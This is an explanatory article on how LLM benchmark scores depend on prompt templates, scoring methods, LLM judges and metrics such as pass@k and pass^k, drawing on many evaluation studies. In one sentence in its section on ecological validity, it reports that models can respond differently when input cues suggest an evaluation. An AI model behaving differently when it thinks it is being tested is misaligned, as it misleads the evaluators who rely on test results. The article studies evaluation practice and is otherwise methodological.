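# How benchmark formats differ from real prompting, and how the choice of metric changes what a score says about an AI model

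## How a benchmark turns a question into a score

A benchmark is a standard test for an AI model. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

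People often type questions into a chat product, where they write briefly, leave out facts and correct themselves over several turns. Benchmark evaluators usually send each question once, in one fixed layout, through an API (a programming interface to the model). A benchmark score is evidence about how the model behaves under those conditions, and it also depends on the choices evaluators make between the question and the published number.

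### From the question to the answer

A benchmark is made up of items. Each item is a question or task with a reference answer or a test used to decide whether a response is right. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is about as simple as benchmarks get. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, uses it in the essay *Why benchmarking is hard* to show how much is left to decide once the questions and answers are fixed.

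Evaluators wrap each item in a prompt template, the text and layout that surround every question. Epoch AI compared the templates in four software libraries. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness ends its prompt with a request to think step by step. OpenAI's simple-evals includes a similar request and requires a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same wording as simple-evals but omits the request to think. OpenAI's gpt-oss code puts the question first and the answer-format instruction last. Some of these libraries also add a system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, such as a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Wording and layout alone can change a score, and there is no common standard for them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US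 standards agency, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A template may also put solved examples before the real question to show the form an answer should take. Evaluators call a prompt with these examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot".

Next, the software samples the model's answer one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. A setting called temperature, T, controls the pick. The software draws each token with a chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for it. At T = 1 it follows the model's probabilities, and as T approaches 0 the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 1. The default temperatures in the four libraries are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Because sampling makes answers vary, evaluators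 often run the whole benchmark repeatedly and average the scores, typically over 8 to 32 runs for GPQA-Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, attributes some of this remaining variation to the way providers process requests in batches. Many current models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost.

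The model's response may run to several paragraphs, so a program has to find the answer in it. This step, called answer extraction, usually relies on search patterns known as regular expressions. One pattern might look for the word "Answer" followed by a letter from A to D. A response that ends "so the third option is correct" can be right and still score 0, because the pattern finds nothing. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who developed the Harness, point out that a pattern can favour models that write in the form its author expected. Unless evaluators publish their extraction code and the model's outputs, outsiders can hardly tell a failure to follow the format from a wrong answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use a series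 of patterns, backed up by a second language model that extracts the answer.

### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

The trouble with extraction comes from a more general difficulty, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by limiting the possible answers to a short list.

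Evaluators can let the model write its answer and then parse the text, as above. They can also skip the writing and compare how probable the model makes each option as a continuation of the prompt. For an option of m tokens, the log-probability is a sum:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log p(token j | prompt, tokens 1 to j−1), for j = 1 to m

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each additional token adds a negative number or zero, so the plain sum tends to favour short options. If one option is a single token with probability 0.2 and another is four tokens with probability 0.6 each, the longer option has a total probability of 0.6⁴, about 0.13, and loses even though the model gave each of its tokens a much higher probability. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens makes the longer option win. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark,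 reports scores normalised this way, while other evaluators divide by length in bytes.

Another remedy is to label the options with letters and compare only the letters' probabilities. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared test on Arabic and Islamic culture, does this and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling hides how likely the model was to write any of the letters. For example, raw probabilities of 0.028, 0.030, 0.022 and 0.020 become 0.28, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, even though this model would have begun its reply with something else nine times in ten.

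The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Comparing options requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial APIs do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore uses option probabilities for models with public weights and parsed text for closed ones, so a difference in score between an open and a closed model may partly be due to the different scoring methods. Biderman and colleagues see a use for both methods. Generated text is closer to what people receive from a chatbot, while option probabilities allow evaluators to measure small models and "base" models not trained to follow instructions, which may be unable to write a usable answer.

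### LLM judges

Summaries, essays and advice have no list of options and no single correct string, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. The judge typically receives the question, the response and either a reference answer or a rubric, which lists explicit criteria for each scoring level. A program then extracts the grade from the text the judge writes.

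This makes the judge a second measuring instrument with its own prompt template. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check the judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, adds two tests for known biases: swapping the order of the answers when the judge compares a pair, and checking whether it favours longer answers. It also warns that agreement with people does not guarantee correctness, because a fluent mistake can fool both the judge and the human grader.

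### Metrics and averages

The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number. The commonest is accuracy, the share of N items that the model answers correctly:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ c(i), where c(i) = 1 if the answer to item i is correct and 0 otherwise

If each item is run several times, c(i) is the average over the runs. When a benchmark has parts, evaluators must also decide whether to average over questions or over parts. If a model gets 50% of 900 law questions and 90% of 100 physics questions, the average over questions (the micro average) is 54%, and the average over subjects (the macro average) is 70%. According to Biderman and colleagues, this choice changes scores by several percentage points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

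Exact match applies the same all-or-nothing rule to a written answer. It is 1 if the whole output equals the reference and 0 otherwise.

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead. It is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the reference. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the output and the first j tokens of the reference, with d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Then

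d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + s

where s is 0 if output token i equals reference token j, and 1 if it does not. A distance of zero is the same thing as an exact match.

This kind of partial credit doesn't always match the credit a reader would give. If the answer to a sum is 4275 and each digit is one token, the outputs 4215 and 9275 are both at distance 1, but the first is off by 60 and the second by 5,000. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether the metric is suitable for arithmetic. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that it correlates poorly with exact match, which is probably what people ultimately want to know.

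The Brier score measures probabilities rather than finished answers. For one item with K options,

Brier score = Σ (p(k) − o(k))², for k = 1 to K

where p(k) is the model's probability for option k, and o(k) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The benchmark's score is the mean over items. Lower is better: 0 means full confidence in the correct option, and 2 means full confidence in a wrong one. Some authors divide by the number of options, so published values are not always on the same scale.

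A single question with four options shows how much these metrics can differ. An earlier model gives a wrong option a slightly higher probability than the right one, and a slightly better model swaps those two probabilities.

| | Earlier model | Slightly better model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Rival option | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Another wrong option | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Another wrong option | 0.20 | 0.20 |
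| Accuracy on this item | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.697 | 0.657 |

The earlier model's Brier score is 0.72² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.20² = 0.697, and the better model's is 0.70² + 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.20² = 0.657. A probability shift of 0.02 moves accuracy on this item from 0 to 1 but barely changes the Brier score. If many items in a benchmark are this close to a tie, a small improvement in the model can look like a large one. This possibility is central to the dispute over emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

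Accuracy describes this change well for someone who sees only the model's top choice, because the earlier model gives them a wrong answer and the better model gives them a right one. The Brier score can also improve without a model getting better at answering questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with two models that ignore the question. If the correct answer is equally often A, B, C or D, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 0.25 averages 0.75. A model must therefore score below 0.75 to beat an even spread over four options, and both models in the table do so only modestly.

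Readers often care less about the score itself than about which model comes out ahead. Rank correlation measures how far two rankings of the same models agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The usual version is Spearman's, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

where d(i) is the difference between model i's two ranks. If two tests order four models identically except that the top two change places, the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.8. The measure ignores the size of the gaps. If every model lost twenty points in moving from one test to another, ρ would still be 1.

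### What a fixed format can leave out

Ecological validity is how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in ordinary use. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued over its meaning for decades. Wang and colleagues, following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, divide it into the content given to the model, the task the model performs and the context of the interaction.

Content is the wording and information in the request. Biderman and colleagues observe that popular knowledge benchmarks resemble exam questions written for people more than the way people use language models. A hurried request may leave out facts needed to answer it, which an exam question normally supplies.

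A benchmark task can differ from real use even when its wording is natural. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many standard benchmarks for using synthetic or tightly constrained tasks, unlike the ambiguous tasks of professional work. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, reviewers asked whether people would really use a model the way each benchmark does. A fixed question can also leave out part of the task. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that most current tests give the model little room to decide what information to seek, which is often where a real task begins.

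Context covers everything around the exchange. A chat product may add hidden instructions, memory of earlier conversations or search results, which may be absent when an evaluator calls the API. NAAIMES notes that models can also respond differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation.

An artificial test can still be useful. Ecological validity concerns how well a test predicts performance in real use, and a multiple-choice exam that looks nothing like office work could rank models as office workers would. Comparing the two rankings would show whether it does.

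How closely a test's inputs resemble real use is also separate from whether its metric measures what the reader cares about. An evaluator could take a request word for word from a real user and then grade the reply by exact match, marking down good answers for their phrasing. An artificial exam question could have a metric that suits its purpose well. NAAIMES gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about keeping out unqualified ones, so the same outputs deserve different scores from the two firms. Accuracy can also mean more than one thing. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.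 The two estimates may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

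## The same question in different wordings and answer formats

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard for open AI models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, traced the difference to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Harness, while Meta had adapted code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley. Stanford's benchmark suite, HELM, had a third version of the evaluation code.

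The three prompts were almost the same. The Harness added the word "Choices" and left out an opening line that named the subject, and the Berkeley code left out the label "Question". The scoring rules differed more. Berkeley's code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary, so a model scored 0 on a question if that token was some other word, even if it gave the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The Harness added up log-probabilities over each whole option, including both the letter and the text.

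| Model | HELM | Berkeley | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under the Harness than under HELM, and Falcon-40B replaced it in first place. The weakest model scored 7 points higher, perhaps because a model that hasn't learned to connect letters with options can still assign a higher probability to the text of the right option. Across all eight models that Hugging Face tested, the rank correlation between the HELM and Harness scores is 0.90, even though the top-ranked model differs.

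EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the Berkeley code. Scores were still hard to compare, and a year later Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with one simple prompt style for all models and published every raw prompt and prediction.

Scores can also change when only the layout of the prompt changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied formatting choices that don't affect meaning, such as spacing and capitalization. Their tool, FormatSpread, samples plausible formats for a task and reports the range of a model's scores across them. The largest range was 76 accuracy points. Sensitivity persisted in larger models, when prompts included more solved examples, and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions).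 How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

*State of What Art?* (Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024), a large study of prompt variants, found that accuracy differed significantly between variants and that the order of models changed. It called for evaluation with several prompts instead of one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

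### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues doubted that the models themselves were so sensitive to wording. Developers train instruction-following models on tasks in many wordings, so a reworded template should not affect their performance much. The swings might instead come from scoring by option probabilities and strict answer matching.

To find out, they tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond. The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA (stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark they used 12 templates, mostly paraphrases by GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction,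 the option labels and the requested form of reply, but not the question.

They then scored the models in two ways. The conventional method used option probabilities for the multiple-choice tests, word overlap for NarrativeQA and an answer-extraction program for MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional method. The alternative used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide whether the model's answer matched the reference. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's 12 accuracies. For each benchmark, they also averaged Spearman's rank correlation over all 66 pairs of templates.

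When scored by option probabilities, the conventional method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so with at least one template the conventional method scored the model no better than chance, even though it was answering nine in ten questions correctly. Model rankings were also steadier under the judge.

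| Mean rank correlation between templates | Option probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The scores of two older models, Llama 2 7B and the first Mistral 7B, also varied much less with the judge, so the lower variation is unlikely to be just a result of newer models being less sensitive to prompt changes. A judge was unnecessary on MATH, where the conventional program recognises equivalent algebraic expressions and both methods gave a rank correlation of 0.96.

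This is good evidence that some large swings came from scoring. It is weaker evidence that wording hardly matters, for three reasons.

The high correlation on GPQA depends heavily on which models are compared. If the three commercial models always come first in the same order and only the four open ones change places, a correlation of 0.50 among the four becomes about 0.91 among all seven, close to the 0.90 that Hua and colleagues report. Even a random order among the four would give 0.82 on average. The 0.50 figure is more useful to someone choosing between the small open models.

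The multiple-choice comparison also changes both the scoring method and whether the model writes a response. The model writes nothing when it is scored by option probabilities, while the judge grades a written response. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write rather than from using a judge. Scoring the same written responses with a careful extraction program would help separate the two effects.

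The third reason comes from the study's own human check, in which three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, 3,600 answers in total. Their grades agreed well with the judge's. But correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA, where the model was Gemma 2. This is a demanding standard, since one differing result is enough to fail it. Still, an average can stay steady while many individual results change. If a model gets questions 1 to 60 right under one template and questions 11 to 70 right under another, it scores 60 out of 100 both times, although 20 answers have switched between right and wrong. The average is enough for comparing models, but a person with one question cares whether their own wording works.

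### Rewording the questions and the options

Most people vary the question more than the instructions around it. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They left the options and their order unchanged and gave 34 models the original and all five paraphrases. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions.

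They also built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording for each question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the reworded versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts show the direction of the change more than its size, because an average over thousands of questions varies little between random versions, and even a very small difference can put the original score outside the usual range of the reworded scores.

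One possible explanation is that the models had seen the original questions in training and partly remembered them. If so, the effect should be stronger on older benchmarks. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation in that direction, but with six benchmarks it was not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that the paraphrases are slightly less clear than the originals, and the researchers plan to check them further by hand.

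In this study, the models had to reply with an option number alone, and only the most probable first token counted. Six models averaged 0.24, about the level of guessing, and four of the six had identical scores on all six benchmarks, most likely because they chose the same option number every time. This would also help explain why the smaller models with the most consistent answers tended to be the least accurate. Among larger models, greater consistency went with greater accuracy.

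The wording of the options can matter too, because option-probability scoring measures how probable a particular string of words is. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested this by training one small model from scratch on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. The translation changed the phrasing but was meant to preserve the facts. Under standard scoring, the first model still scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, an easier version of the science test, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

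Their remedy, ParaEval, gives each option up to five paraphrases besides the original wording and keeps the best:

score(option i) = the largest log P(wording j of option i | question), over all its wordings j

The option with the highest score counts as the answer. Scoring this way reduced the gap to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and put the second model about 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. It also narrowed the gap between models trained on matching English and Spanish text. At one billion parameters, that gap fell from 2.7 points to 0.5 on MMLU.

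A rule that flattened every difference between models would also shrink these gaps, but ParaEval appears to preserve real differences. Under standard scoring, the English model with eight billion parameters beats the one-billion version by 7.7 points on MMLU, and under ParaEval it still does. The paper also reports that replacing only the correct option with its best paraphrase raised the smallest models' accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, which Janeiro and colleagues interpret as knowledge that the benchmark's wording had hidden. This result is less informative, because the best of several wordings can never be less probable than the original, so the change can only help a model, whether or not it knows the answer. When every option is replaced in the same way, scores move by a few points at most and sometimes fall.

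A more basic choice is whether the model sees the options at all. In the cloze format the prompt contains only the question, while in the multiple-choice format it also lists the options. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) tested both formats, with five handwritten wordings each, in *FIN-bench-v2*, a set of Finnish benchmarks. When the models could see the options, the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.57 to 0.70, but that of Poro 34B Chat, a model built for Finnish, fell from 0.87 to 0.53 on a test of analogies. On many tasks the five wordings gave similar scores, but on the reading test Belebele the average over all models ranged from 0.37 to 0.57 across wordings. These scores all come from option probabilities, so Hua and colleagues' objection could apply to them.

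### Whether the judges are reliable

If judge models are meant to remove the effect of wording, the wording of their own instructions should not matter much. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judge models on 12 datasets, with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judgement. For instance, they asked the judges whether a response is "understandable" in one prompt and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend" in another.

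They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance. When a judge graded the same material repeatedly with one prompt, κ was 0.89. When the prompt changed, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to an average of 0.40 in its breakdown by task. Either is a large drop. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

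The results varied a lot with the judge and the task. When judges graded the correctness of answers on a five-point scale, κ ranged from 0.20 with Qwen3-VL to 0.85 with GPT-oss-120B. The wording of the judge's prompt also changed which of four models came out ahead, though on one dialogue test the ranking never changed. On correctness in SQuAD, a reading test, the average agreement between rankings was only 0.18 by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

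This doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' result, because their judge only had to check whether a final answer matched a reference. On the multiple-choice tests, it agreed almost perfectly with the human majority, with a kappa of about 0.98 or higher. On NarrativeQA, where answers are phrases about a story, kappa was 0.67, and the human graders agreed with one another about as poorly. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got almost the same scores. But they never reworded the judge's instructions, so their stability figures don't cover that source of variation. A judge is probably safe for checking which option a model chose, but evaluators have more reason to try several prompts when the judge grades on a scale.

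### Whether rankings are steadier than scores

Defenders of benchmarks often argue that people mainly use them to compare models, and that rankings are more stable than scores. Lunardi and colleagues' results support this. Most models did worse on reworded questions, but Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, gives the history behind this defence in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and constantly reused its test data, which statistics textbooks advise against. Rankings on ImageNet still carried over well to other datasets, though accuracies did not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites the clearest experiment, from 2019.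 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt does not extend this conclusion to today's broad tests of language models, for two reasons. First, developers train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so one model may have been trained on more material like the test than another. Second, a benchmark that combines many tasks into one ranking has the same problems as a voting system. For example, adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

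Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language benchmarks rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. They propose giving every model the same additional training on each benchmark's task before testing it. This compares how well models can perform after equal preparation, which is useful to developers. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without that training.

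Epoch AI, by contrast, finds high rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that have at least five models in common. The two findings may be compatible if Epoch AI's comparisons span a wider range of ability. Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models do, with average accuracies from 0.24 to 0.87, and only a very large effect of wording could reorder models that far apart.

Two models are most likely to change places when their scores are close and a rewording affects them differently, as FormatSpread found that format changes often do. In Hua and colleagues' judged results on ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 averages 0.826 and Ministral 0.835, and each varies by about 0.01 between templates. If they varied independently, with a normal distribution, Llama would score higher than Ministral under roughly one template in four. Gemma 2, at 0.903, would almost never score below either. So a ranking can reliably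 separate strong models from weak ones but be of little use to a buyer choosing between two close competitors, and even the order found through an API may change in a chat product.

### Averaging over wordings

The simplest remedy is to run the benchmark with several templates and report the average and the spread. Kytöniemi and colleagues do this with their five wordings. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over five randomly chosen templates has a standard error of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points.

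Averaging across templates only helps if the scoring works under each one, so evaluators need to check the scoring first. The average of Gemma 2's scores, which fell between 0.25 and 0.90, would still understate what the model could do.

Subasic and colleagues apply the same idea to judges. They found the best agreement with human ratings when they kept a grade only if more than half of five judge prompts produced it. On one dataset the correlation was 0.63, against 0.54 for a plain average of the five grades. Part of that gain probably comes from leaving out difficult cases, since on scales with more than two grades the prompts reached a majority only 59% of the time. When they used averages for the cases without a majority, the method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

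Cost is the other difficulty, because a hundred templates and a thousand questions make 100,000 answers. PromptEval, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a fraction of them. The method is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. The evaluator runs the model on only some of the cells and fits a statistical model to the results. In its simplest form, this is

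P(correct answer to question i under template t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(t) − b(i))))

where a(t) says how well the template suits the model and b(i) how hard the question is. If a template does well on questions that most other templates get wrong, its a(t) rises, even if the evaluator tried it on only a few questions. The fitted values then fill the empty cells, and the average of each row estimates that template's score.

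A company that writes one prompt for its product can test several and keep the best, so the upper end of this distribution is relevant to it. Someone who offers the AI model to the public can't control how people ask, and may care more about the lower end. The simple form of the statistical model assumes that a template makes all questions easier or all of them harder, so it is better suited to estimating total scores than to predicting whether the AI model will still answer a particular question correctly after it is reworded.

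The distribution also depends on which templates are included. Hua and colleagues' set for NarrativeQA includes one in the style of a game show and another that asks the model to whisper its reply. A model that handles these is robust in a sense, but its average score across them may not match its score on the wordings people actually use.

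## One success in five attempts, or five out of five

An average over wordings doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same questions each time. Evaluators use pass@k when one success in several attempts is enough, as it is for a programmer who can test several suggestions. They use pass^k when every attempt has to succeed, as in a shop's refund system that must work for every customer.

### At least one success: pass@k

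Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues took the metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, each with about eight unit tests that run the model's code and check the result.

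There were two reasons for this design. Very different programs can do the same job, so comparing the model's code with a reference text would mark down correct answers. Drawing many samples also roughly imitates the way programmers try something, test it and fix it.

To estimate pass@k, they drew n = 200 samples per problem and counted the c correct ones. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, the estimate for one problem is

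pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct sample. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain neither correct sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The benchmark's score is the average over problems.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Much of the value of extra samples depends on having the tests. Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the best one, but only 44.5% when the pick was the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

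Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that the metric is "exponentially forgiving". Brooker's example is a twenty-sided die that succeeds on one face, or 5% of the time, but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Something similar can happen with real models. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 8,192 attempts at each problem in a set of probability problems, and its pass@k reached 1. The whole set had only 30 different answers, so guessing could have produced much of that score.

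One proposed metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Two versions of the same small model, trained by different methods (GRPO and GSPO), scored almost the same on a set of mathematics tasks with one attempt, at 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO version scored higher when a problem counted as solved at a success rate of at least 20% (22.7% against 20.3%), but the GSPO version scored higher when the threshold was 80% (15.4% against 12.0%).

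### Every attempt succeeds: pass^k

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out requests. A company may handle the same kind of request thousands of times, and an agent that succeeds in only one conversation out of eight fails the other seven customers.

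In τ-bench, the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a shop's or an airline's database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other products, and if only one is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The researchers refined each instruction until the policy allowed only one outcome. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information, which here includes two amounts of money.

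For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others much less often.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt will succeed three times in a row 42% of the time. It adds that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. That is roughly true of tasks with middling success rates, but if an agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others, neither metric changes with k.

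Random faults in a test lower pass^k more than they lower a single-attempt score. Of 115 retail conversations with GPT-4o, 40 failed. Yao and colleagues traced four of those failures to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If the simulated customer made a random mistake in 3% of conversations, about 22% of tasks would have at least one spoiled conversation over eight attempts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found more faults in the original tasks and grading.

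Leading models now routinely pass 80% of tasks in the older τ-bench domains on one attempt. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, adds a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5% on one attempt and 9.3% on pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, so the pass^4 score more than doubled while single-attempt success rose by about half. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists Qwen3.8 Max as the best model on this domain, at 51.3%.

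It is less clear that agents in general are becoming more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two agent benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. One of its measures scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate, so a task the agent always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0, although its users are better off. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

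### Accessibility profiles

The simulated customer in τ-bench words its messages differently each time. Most repeated tests, by contrast, send the model an identical prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, changed the wording deliberately. For each question q, they measured its accessibility A(q), the share of equivalent formulations that the model answers correctly. The accessibilities of all the questions in a benchmark make up the model's accessibility profile. For k formulations drawn independently,

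Access@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − A(q))^k

Reliable@k = the average over questions of A(q)^k

Access@k is the chance that the model answers at least one of the k formulations correctly, and Reliable@k is the chance that it answers all k correctly. At k = 1, both equal the mean accessibility.

Suppose two models both have a mean accuracy of 0.6. The consistent model answers 60% of the questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none. The variable model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly under any wording.

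| | Mean accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variable model | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

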